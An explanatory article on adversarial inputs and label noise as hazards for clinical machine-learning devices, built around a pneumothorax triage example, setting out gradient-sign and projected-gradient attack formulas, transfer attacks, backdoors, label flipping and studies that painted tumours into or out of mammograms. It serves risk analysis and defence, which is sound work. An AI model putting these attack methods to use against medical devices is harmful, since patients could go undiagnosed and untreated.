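# Adversarial inputs and label noise as hazards for clinical machine-learning systems

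## What are adversarial inputs and label noise, and why do they count as hazards?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Label noise is error in the labels of a model's data, such as "no pneumothorax" recorded for a patient who has one. Both can occur wherever people use machine learning, which is software fitted to examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. They deserve particular attention in medicine because a hospital may act on the output and because most medical labels are opinions. For example, a radiologist may judge from a film that a lung has collapsed, and often nobody confirms it with a further scan.

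Security researchers have done most of the work on manipulated inputs, and statisticians and clinicians most of the work on wrong labels. Medical device rules cover both, because they require manufacturers to account for every foreseeable way a product could injure a patient, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

### A device that looks for collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse partly or completely. Small ones sometimes heal without treatment, but a large one under pressure can stop the circulation, so delays in reading the X-ray matter. Triage software tries to shorten the delay by analysing each chest X-ray on arrival and moving suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. This software is a good running example because it is simple and real versions are on the market.

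The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Milvue's SmartChest in May 2024, having cleared a similar device, Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE, in August 2023. Both look for pneumothorax and for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Neither gives a diagnosis or sends alerts, and a radiologist still has to read the films the software leaves unflagged. The example device differs from SmartChest only in that it reorders the queue itself, while SmartChest just attaches a flag.

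Both products make mistakes even when nobody interferes with them. In Qure.ai's test, the software flagged 190 of 201 films with a pneumothorax and wrongly flagged 15 of 412 films without one. Milvue reports a sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) of 92.7% for pneumothorax. Attacks and bad labels add to these misses, and someone looking at a single missed film usually couldn't tell whether an attack, bad labels or ordinary error caused it.

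### One image and one label

An X-ray machine saves each film as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with the pixels in one part and details such as the patient's age in a header. The file goes to the hospital's picture archive, which forwards a copy to the triage software. Qure.ai's product can also take films straight from the X-ray machine. The software resizes the image and adjusts its brightness values, the model computes a score, and a small result file goes back to the archive. For SmartChest, that file contains the words "SUSPECTED FINDING" or "CASE PROCESSED", which the worklist reads. In Milvue's tests, the whole process took about 2.3 seconds on a local server and 28.5 seconds on a cloud server, where the film also has to travel over a network.

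The film can go wrong at any of these stops. A patient who moves will blur it. Someone with access to the machine, the archive or the network can change its pixels. Errors in the header data matter too. SmartChest returns "NOT PROCESSED" for side views and for patients outside its age range, so a mistyped birth date could presumably keep a film from being analyzed. An intruder might also bypass the model and rewrite the result file on its way back. That would harm the patient just as much, but in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and an altered result file is not an adversarial input.

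The label begins as a sentence in a radiologist's report, such as "small right apical pneumothorax". Months later, someone building a training set turns that sentence into a yes or a no by hand or with a program that searches the text, or asks other doctors to reread the image. They record the answer in a table beside the image's identifier. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the table.

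Labels can also go wrong in several ways. The radiologist may have missed the collapsed lung. A follow-up report may say only "appearances unchanged" without naming the pneumothorax, so the program records that there is none. Two identifiers may get swapped, or someone with write access may deliberately alter the table. All four look the same in the finished table, where each appears as a film with the wrong label.

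A few wrong labels can matter when a finding is rare. Milvue trained SmartChest on 9,560 images from four French institutions. Of these, 7,412 had no findings and only 713 showed a pneumothorax. If 36 of those 713 had been labeled "no findings", the model would have lost one in twenty of its positive examples, while the negative group would have grown by about half a percent, too little to notice from the totals. There is no sign that this happened, but Milvue's public summary doesn't say how the company made its training labels. For the test labels, it says that two radiologists read each film independently and a third settled disagreements.

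### The terms, applied to the device

An evasion attack targets a trained model through the inputs it receives in use. For example, someone could alter a chest X-ray that shows a pneumothorax, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and cause a triage device to leave it in the routine queue.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a manufacturer uses to train, fine-tune or update a model. On the example device, an insider might relabel a few dozen images of collapsed lungs as normal before training, which NIST calls label flipping. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, the device might work correctly except on films with a certain small mark in one corner, where it reports nothing suspicious.

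Label noise is random if the errors occur by chance, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box on unrelated films. It is systematic if the errors follow a pattern. For example, the text-searching program that enters a "no" for every report of "appearances unchanged" makes its errors on patients already under observation for a pneumothorax, so the device may learn that films like theirs are normal.

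Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model. For the example device, the attacker would have a copy of the trained model and know what went into it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can only submit films and see which ones the device flags. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical. It regards white-box attacks as resting on very strong assumptions that are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. A high white-box success rate therefore describes the worst case, while a hospital may be more interested in the risk under ordinary conditions.

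Prompt injection is text or image content that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. This attack does not affect a device that only classifies X-rays, but it would become relevant if the hospital added a language model to draft reports from the same patient's record.

| Stage | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning, including the planting of a backdoor | Random or systematic label noise in the training labels |
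| Testing | Tampering with test films or their labels so that a faulty model passes | Label noise in the reference standard, the labels taken as the truth when a model is tested |
| Use | Evasion; presenting the trigger to a model with a backdoor | Poor films and wrong header data; label noise only where the device goes on learning from labels collected in use |

A backdoor appears in two rows because the attacker needs access twice, once to plant it and once to present the trigger. The deliberate attack on testing is the least familiar entry. According to NIST, research has dealt predominantly with attacks at the training stage or after deployment, which leaves out the stage between them where a manufacturer decides whether the model is good enough to sell. (NIST's phrase "testing data control" can mislead here. It refers to control over the inputs of a model already in use.)

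### From a wrong label to an injured patient

The risk terms used here come from ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Harm is "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after the manufacturer has put its controls in place. The standard covers data and systems security, so a manipulated X-ray belongs in the same risk file (the manufacturer's record of hazards, risk estimates and controls) as a faulty cable.

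"Risk" has a second meaning in related documents. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, points out that general standards on AI risk define it as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. That definition suits a company concerned about its plans, but it would allow a model's disappointing accuracy to count as a risk even if no patient could be harmed.

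For the example device, a complete chain might begin when the text-searching program labels a batch of follow-up films negative for pneumothorax, although they show one. The manufacturer trains the model on these films, and the finished model gives low scores to films that show only a thin rim of air around the lung. A patient then arrives in an emergency department with such a film, and the device does not flag it. This incorrect output is the hazard. In the sequence of events that follows, the film stays behind forty others in the queue, and the doctor on duty, who sees no flag, does not telephone the radiologist. The patient is now in a hazardous situation, with a missed, untreated pneumothorax and air still building up. The harm occurs when the lung collapses completely and the circulation fails.

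Any of these steps might have gone differently and prevented the harm. The queue could have been short that night, or the doctor might have listened to the chest and acted without waiting for the film. Harm is therefore less likely than a wrong output, and the 11 missed films in Qure.ai's test are a count of hazards that does not directly measure injuries.

Calling the output the hazard and the label a cause is partly a matter of convention. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication all fit ISO's definition of a hazard, so the institute reserves the word for the last element in the chain of causes before the hazardous situation and treats the bug as a root cause. If a device delivers only information, that last element is naturally the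 information. IMDRF (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, broadly takes this view, describing the hazards of software as mainly "information-related" and giving erroneous or delayed information as examples. Elsewhere, however, it gives erroneous outputs as an example of hazardous situations.

Strictly, a wrong label is a cause and the incorrect output is the hazard, but guidance often lists the data fault itself among the hazards or risks. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April 2026, includes "labelling or annotation errors" among the risks of AI-enabled devices, in a separate group from inaccurate outputs. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the machine-learning guidance that ISO published in June 2026 has a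 15-row table of hazards that covers both data quality and diagnostic information. Either approach is safe if a manufacturer uses it consistently. The strict one is useful here because an altered film, a poisoned training table and an accidental labelling mistake all lead to the same unflagged X-ray and the same untreated patient. The severity is therefore the same for all three, and only the probability has to be worked out separately.

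### Good scores, bad device

A normal test may not reveal these causes, because manufacturers test on films that nobody has tampered with. A version of Qure.ai's model with a backdoor could still flag 190 of the 201 collapsed lungs, since none of the 201 films would contain the trigger. Such a test also misses evasion, because the altered film does not exist until an attacker makes it.

Wrong labels are also hard to detect when the same mistake gets into both the training data and the reference standard. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the 412 films labeled free of pneumothorax in Qure.ai's test really showed one, and that the device flagged none of the 20. The test would have counted all 20 as correct, and the published sensitivity would still be 94.5%, while the true figure would be 190 out of 221, or 86%. Qure.ai had three thoracic radiologists set the reference standard for its test,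 which protects against one reader's carelessness but less well against a pneumothorax so faint that all three would call the film normal.

NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to detect this way because they change the output for only a small set of inputs. Similarly, gross labeling errors should be easier to spot than a consistent error about one kind of patient.

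Adversarial inputs differ from honest labelling errors in that they are deliberate, which makes their likelihood harder to estimate. A manufacturer can estimate the rate of honest labelling errors by asking experts to re-read a sample of films, and the estimate should stay roughly valid as long as the labelling process stays the same. How often a wrong label leads to a wrong output needs a separate test. Attacks have no such rate, because an attacker chooses the film and the moment and may change his method once a defence appears. A record of no attacks so far is therefore weak evidence about next year. As IMDRF observes, security specialists often judge exploitability (how easily an attacker could use a weakness, given the access, skill and effort it takes) instead of the probability of harm for this reason.

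Intent can also be hard to classify. A clinician who enters a more serious diagnosis code to obtain a higher payment acts deliberately, but without thinking of the model that a company will later train on those codes. The result is systematic label noise, which a manufacturer can measure like any other labelling error. If the clinician had entered the same codes to mislead the model, it would be data poisoning, even though the training table would be identical.

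## How can an invisible change to an input reverse a model's answer?

A model's score for an X-ray combines contributions from tens of thousands of pixels. If an attacker nudges every pixel by an amount too small to see, each in the direction that raises the score, the nudges add up to a large change in the score. The simplest model that shows this multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and sums the results.

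### Fifty thousand small nudges

Suppose the pneumothorax triage device were a linear model of this kind. It shrinks each film to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, so on an ordinary film the contributions largely cancel. Say that for one film they sum to −2. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts this sum, called the logit (z), to a probability. The model therefore gives a 12% chance of pneumothorax, and the film stays in the routine queue.

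Now someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which is one grey level, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Each pixel adds 0.02 × 1/255, or about 0.00008, to the logit. Together, the 50,176 pixels add about 3.94, which raises the logit to +1.94 and the probability to 87%. Reversing the changes would lower the probability for a film of a real collapsed lung from 88% to 13%, which is the more dangerous error.

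Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total change in the logit is √50,176 × 0.02 × 1/255, or about 0.018. The logit would typically end up between −2.02 and −1.98. Both kinds of change move every pixel by one grey level, but the coordinated change shifts the logit 224 times as far as a typical random one. A model that copes well with grainy films can therefore still fail under attack.

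*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this arithmetic. If a model has n inputs with an average weight of size m, and each input moves by ε, the score can shift by ε × m × n. Images with fewer pixels therefore need larger changes to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels each. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

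### The gradient methods

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. For any particular film, though, one can calculate how much the network's error would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes together form the gradient, and close to that film they play the part of the weights. Training relies on a similar calculation, but it adjusts the model's parameters to make the error smaller, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to make it larger. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does this in one step:

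x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered image, y is the correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope (+1, −1, or 0 where the slope is flat). The size limit ε is the most that any pixel value may change.

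The iterated form takes several smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of one step. The projection, Π, returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. The best-known version, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the limit. Taking several steps usually makes an attack stronger because the slopes change as the image changes, so a single long step may follow directions that no longer apply.

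Researchers use ε as a rough stand-in for invisibility. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) compared altered and original images side by side. Changes of up to 1% of the brightness range were almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides but already faintly visible on chest X-rays. The first authors judged this by eye and acknowledge that a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

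They also checked that the direction of a change matters more than its size. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On chest X-rays, a one-step attack cut the AUC from 0.75 to 0.55. When they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions, the AUC stayed at 0.75.

The pixel arithmetic helps explain why small changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow's account is that they behave like linear models. Many networks are made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and on this account an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that there are more kinks in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The one-step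 method still works, presumably because the loss can keep rising overall while its slope changes along the way.

### Attacking a model from outside

Both formulas contain θ, so only a white-box attacker can use them directly. Universal perturbations and transfer make the attacker's job easier.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a model fail on most images when added to them, so an attacker has to compute it only once. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found models for skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia vulnerable to such patterns. The attacker may not need medical images to make one. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes using everyday pictures to attack medical models that had first been trained on such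 pictures.

Transfer means that an input altered to fool one model also fools another. An outsider can then train a substitute, called a surrogate model, run the gradient method on it, and submit the altered input to the real device without seeing the device's parameters. This works when the two models have similar boundaries between "diseased" and "healthy", so a change that crosses one boundary also crosses the other. The attack's success therefore depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

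The 2020 study by Bortsova and colleagues is old and covers only two network designs, but it separates the ways a surrogate can differ from its target. The attackers could not query the target. Some models began with random parameters, and others were pre-trained, which here means they began with parameters learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over one-step and iterated attacks.

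| Target and surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pre-training, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pre-trained, same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
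| Neither pre-trained, same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pre-trained, different designs, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that the retinal model scored every diseased eye below every healthy one. Pre-training made attacks transfer much more strongly between models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, even when the models had different designs. On the lymph-node slides, pre-training weakened transfer and hadn't improved the model's ordinary performance. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that shared pre-training matters only as far as the models retain what they learned from it. The weakening disappeared when they repeated the test with targets trained on a tenth of the data.

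Attacks were weaker when the surrogate was trained on different data, even though both halves came from the same collection. They would probably be weaker still from a real outsider. SmartChest, for example, was trained on X-rays from four French institutions, while an attacker with only public X-rays would have images from other hospitals and machines, with different labels. But keeping training data private does not guarantee protection. A pre-trained retinal model with a small private training set still fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when attacked using a surrogate with the same design and pre-training but different images.

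Later work outside medicine supports the finding on pre-training. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports roughly 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets, using 352 models fine-tuned from publicly available networks. Even simple attacks on the public starting network could beat strong methods that query the target, and they came close to white-box performance. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 network designs, found that attacks transferred more effectively when the surrogate had undergone adversarial training (training on manipulated inputs so that the model learns to resist them).

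More recent medical evidence is weaker than it appears. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on chest X-rays transferred from one convolutional network to another 53% of the time, and every time between transformers, a newer type of model. But the models were trained on ImageNet, not on medical images, so these results provide little evidence of how a diagnostic device would respond.

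### Are medical models especially vulnerable?

The claim that medical-image models are easier to fool than models for everyday photographs comes largely from Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, another paper now mainly of historical interest. They ran white-box attacks on models for retinal disease, skin cancer and pneumothorax. The iterated attacks succeeded almost every time with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, while earlier work on everyday photographs had often needed more than 8/255.

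That comparison is unfair. Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas the figure for photographs came from attacks with the harder task of producing one particular wrong answer. Their pneumothorax model was also right on 94% of clean films but had an AUC of only 0.61, so it could barely distinguish films with pneumothorax from those without. In Bortsova's black-box tests, changes became visible before they reduced performance much, which suggests that medical systems may not be so easy to attack from outside.

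A later, fairer test partly supported the claim. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) ran the same one-step attack on models trained on seven sets of radiology images and four of everyday images. The attack usually did more damage to the radiology models. Konz and Mazurowski link this to "label sharpness", which measures how alike two images can be and still carry different labels. Pictures of a cat and a lorry differ all over, but a thin rim of air is enough to change the label on a chest X-ray, so the model has to change its answer in response to a small difference. However, the correlation between label sharpness and damage varied widely, from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the network and the limit on the size of the alteration, and Konz and Mazurowski accept that other differences between the datasets could be responsible.

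Another reason Ma and colleagues offered was the texture of medical images, which are full of fine biological detail. Maps of what influenced the model showed it responding to large areas unrelated to the disease. The team conceded that this explanation was only partial, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too. A CT study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), found that successful attacks consistently changed certain texture features while most global image statistics stayed stable. This fits the texture explanation but doesn't show that more textured images are easier to attack.

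The reason they stressed most was that hospitals' models are too large for the job. They argued that when the task is only to tell diseased from healthy, networks designed to recognise a thousand kinds of object end up with a sharp loss surface, meaning that the loss rises steeply with small changes to the image. This sharpness is close to a restatement of the vulnerability, so their main claim is that excess model size causes it.

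*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer network with the 50-layer ResNet-50 on chest X-rays. Both scored between 96% and 97% on clean images. Under the same iterated attack, the smaller network kept 88% accuracy, while the larger one fell below 1%.

Architecture clearly matters, but the evidence that size alone makes a network vulnerable is weaker than Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. An eight-layer ResNet fell to 15%, and having three more layers than the five-layer network can hardly account for that. The five-layer network also had a different structure, with wide filters and, by its published description, about 8.5 million weights, so it was shallow but not tiny. After adversarial training the ranking was mixed, with the eight-layer network strongest on X-rays and skin images and ResNet-50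 strongest on retinal scans.

A rival explanation puts the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that predict the label, even though small changes can disrupt them and they mean nothing to a human viewer. A model trained only to be accurate will use these patterns, and an attacker can flip them without changing anything a radiologist would look at. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found such patterns in all five medical datasets they tested. The idea would also help to explain transfer, since two models trained on similar images would learn the same patterns.

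This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes altered inputs that exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights rather than directly using these patterns.

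The disagreement affects how manufacturers can fix the problem. If the models are vulnerable because they are too large, a manufacturer can choose a smaller one and lose little accuracy. If they rely on fragile patterns that carry real diagnostic information, making them ignore those patterns will somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary films.

### Why text needs other methods

None of this applies directly to a radiology report. A language model converts each word, or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers, and a gradient can be computed with respect to those numbers. But shifting them slightly gives a list that matches no word. Nobody can type that list into a record, so the attacker has to replace one word with another.

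An attacker can alter text by substituting a near-synonym, misspelling a term so that readers still understand it but the model receives unfamiliar fragments, or inserting words that add nothing clinically. The gradient can still indicate which words most affect the model's answer, but the attacker can't simply follow it to a change that works and has to search through candidates instead.

Text also has no good equivalent of ε. Changing each pixel by one grey level never turns an image of a collapsed lung into one of a healthy lung, but adding "no" before "pneumothorax" reverses the report's meaning, and a model should change its answer in response. Researchers can limit the number of altered words or require the new wording to stay close in meaning, but someone still has to judge whether a clinician would read both versions the same way.

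## How easily are models that read medical images and heart traces misled?

An attacker with a full copy of a model can make it misread almost any medical image, often with a change that people overlook. Researchers reported this for eye, chest and skin images in 2018 and for heart traces a year later. It is less clear how well attackers do without that copy, and published success rates are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing.

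### Eyes, chest films and moles

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three models on public images, one each to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer, pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three were ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The pneumothorax model is a reasonable research counterpart of the triage device.

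The team attacked each model with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box version, they computed the changes on a separately trained network with the same architecture. They also pasted a visible, computed patch over part of the image and compared it with a patch cut from a real image of the opposite class. The table gives each model's accuracy.

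| Images | Eye disease | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small pixel changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The models' average confidence was 100% on the white-box images, compared with 96% on unaltered X-rays, so a rule that sends low-confidence films to a radiologist would not have caught the errors.

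The black-box figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do. The surrogate had the same architecture and pre-training as the target, and apparently the same training data, and Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transfer best under similar conditions. Finlayson and colleagues judged the small changes imperceptible without testing whether clinicians could see them.

In the bottom row, a patch from a real image left the pneumothorax model with 92.1% accuracy but reduced its AUC from 0.94 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Healthy films probably outnumbered the others by so much that a nearly useless model could still be right most of the time. For a rare finding, a manufacturer therefore needs the AUC or sensitivity under attack as well as accuracy.

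### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line over time. Standard gradient attacks work badly on ECGs because they leave small square steps on the line, which no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues solved this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) by averaging each change with its neighbours in time, which keeps the line smooth. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

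The researchers attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a public competition in 2017. They used the competition's data, 8,528 single-lead recordings of the kind a smartwatch makes. The network sorted traces into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy on the tenth of the recordings kept for testing. A white-box attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the traces it had read correctly, which would lower accuracy to about 23% if the traces it had already misread stayed misread. For traces showing atrial fibrillation, the researchers aimed for the answer "normal", the error most likely to leave a patient untreated.

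Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs, so the changes had hardly affected the medical content. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in a pair. They succeeded 95% of the time with the standard method but only 62% with the smoothed one; guessing would give 50%.

*ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar, smaller check. Three cardiologists classified 12 heart traces and three altered versions of each, in shuffled order, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They noticed subtle disturbances but thought the instrument might have caused them. This suggests that an attacker can use a visible change if a busy reader would attribute it to a loose electrode.

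The network usually still misread the altered traces after random noise was added to them. Han and colleagues added noise to one altered trace 1,000 times, smoothed the results, and found that the network misread every one. Across all the traces they had successfully attacked, the network still misread the altered version with noise added in 87.6% of cases.

### Mammograms with tumours painted in or out

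Unlike the attacks described so far, the one in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) changed the medical content itself. The team trained one image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women at one medical centre. This was not a black-box test, because part of the training set-up started from a copy of the diagnostic model under attack.

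The diagnostic model had an AUC of 0.82 and, before any attack, correctly classified 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 normal ones. After the generators altered these 363 images, the model classified 42 of the 44 cancer images as normal and 209 of the 319 normal images as cancerous, an overall success rate of 69.1% for the attack.

The model may not have been at fault. If a generator erased a tumour, "no cancer" is the correct reading of the altered picture, even though the woman has cancer. The study doesn't show how often that happened, because nobody asked radiologists to diagnose the altered images. The difference matters to a manufacturer because a more robust network would help against the small pixel changes in the earlier studies but could do little about a tumour that is no longer in the file. Proof that nobody had altered the file since the X-ray machine made it would help against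 both.

Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists to tell real images from altered ones in a set of 436, split evenly between the two. They then showed the radiologists 100 altered images next to the originals, with the differences marked, and repeated the test on new images.

| Reader's experience in breast imaging | Altered images spotted, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
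|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Experience did not predict success, and the training had mixed results. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images afterwards but also rejected about half of the real ones, which suggests the reader had become more suspicious rather than better at judging the images. Painting out tumours was the more dangerous change, and these tumours were no easier to find. Before training, the readers spotted between 24% and 68% of them.

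These rates are probably higher than a hospital could expect. The readers knew they were judging whether each image was real, and half of the images were not. In a screening clinic, where nearly every image is genuine and the radiologist is looking for cancer, an altered image would be easier to miss.

### Pathology slides and the case for transformers

Most of the models above were convolutional networks, which interpret an image by combining small local patterns. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) concluded that transformers are inherently harder to attack and that products for reading tissue slides should use them.

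The researchers trained both kinds of model to tell three types of kidney cancer apart, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from a different hospital. The table shows the white-box results under projected gradient descent. The last two columns give the share of predictions that the attack changed, in a separate count on small image tiles.

| Limit on change per pixel | ResNet AUC | Transformer AUC | ResNet predictions changed | Transformer predictions changed |
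|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | – | – |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 34.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 50.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | – | – | 64.0% | 60.9% |

The transformer was more robust than the ResNet when the attack was limited to small changes. Altering 14.4% of its predictions took a change six times as large as the ResNet needed. The gap was wider under a black-box attack, which never uses the gradient. At the 0.0015 limit, that attack altered 3.1% of the transformer's predictions and 24.0% of the ResNet's. The transformer was also more robust on a second task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, where the attack cut the ResNet's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000. A larger convolutional network with more pre-training did no better than the ResNet overall, so size and pre-training are unlikely to explain the transformer's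 advantage.

But these changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0015 is less than half of one grey level. At 0.1, the advantage had almost disappeared. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues play down that result because 0.1 is close to the point where people begin to notice the change, but they set that point by showing three image tiles to one doctor. They report no results between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that includes the 0.02 that Finlayson's team used.

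Newer evidence from larger changes is much less reassuring. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven pathology foundation models, which are large networks, mostly transformers, trained on huge collections of slides and reused for many tasks. The team computed one noise pattern using UNI2-h and added it to tissue images that had not been used to fit either the pattern or the classifier. UNI2-h's accuracy at naming nine tissue types fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, about chance level. The same pattern cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the attackers had used neither model's parameters.

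The pattern also worked on images from other collections and on two convolutional models. On one collection, KimiaNet's score fell from 92.8% to 46.9%. A quick one-step attack did far less damage, leaving UNI2-h at 67.2%, so a manufacturer who tests only with that attack could greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

The noise could change a pixel by up to 20 grey levels, or 8% of the usual 0–255 scale. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as visually almost indistinguishable from the originals. That claim deserves caution, since Bortsova's team made a similar claim only for changes of up to 1% on tissue slides.

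Pathologists diagnose whole slides, and there the effect was smaller. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a model that answers written questions about a slide, with noise computed on its own image-reading component. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Some questions suffered more. On whether a tumour carries oestrogen receptors, which helps decide treatment, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. (Prompt injection through an image works differently.)

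### What an attack success rate counts

Many of these results are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works, but it is difficult to define what counts as working.

Suppose the triage device flags 90 of 100 films that show a pneumothorax, and an attack hides 45 of those 90. The attack's success rate is 50% if we count only the films the device had read correctly, but 55% if we count all wrong answers after the attack, because the device had already missed 10. If a poor device flags only 20 of the 100 films and an attack hides 10 of them, the first method still gives 50%, but the second gives 90%, because the device had already missed 80.

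Han's and Zhou's teams counted only inputs that the model had read correctly before the attack, while Curl and colleagues counted every wrong answer after it. Curl's team ran seven attack methods on seven models and four sets of medical images, with limits on the change from 2/255 to 32/255, and concluded that the success rate alone is a misleading measure. In their data it had almost no correlation with the size of the change or with how similar the original and altered images looked, so an invisible attack could have the same success rate as an obvious one.

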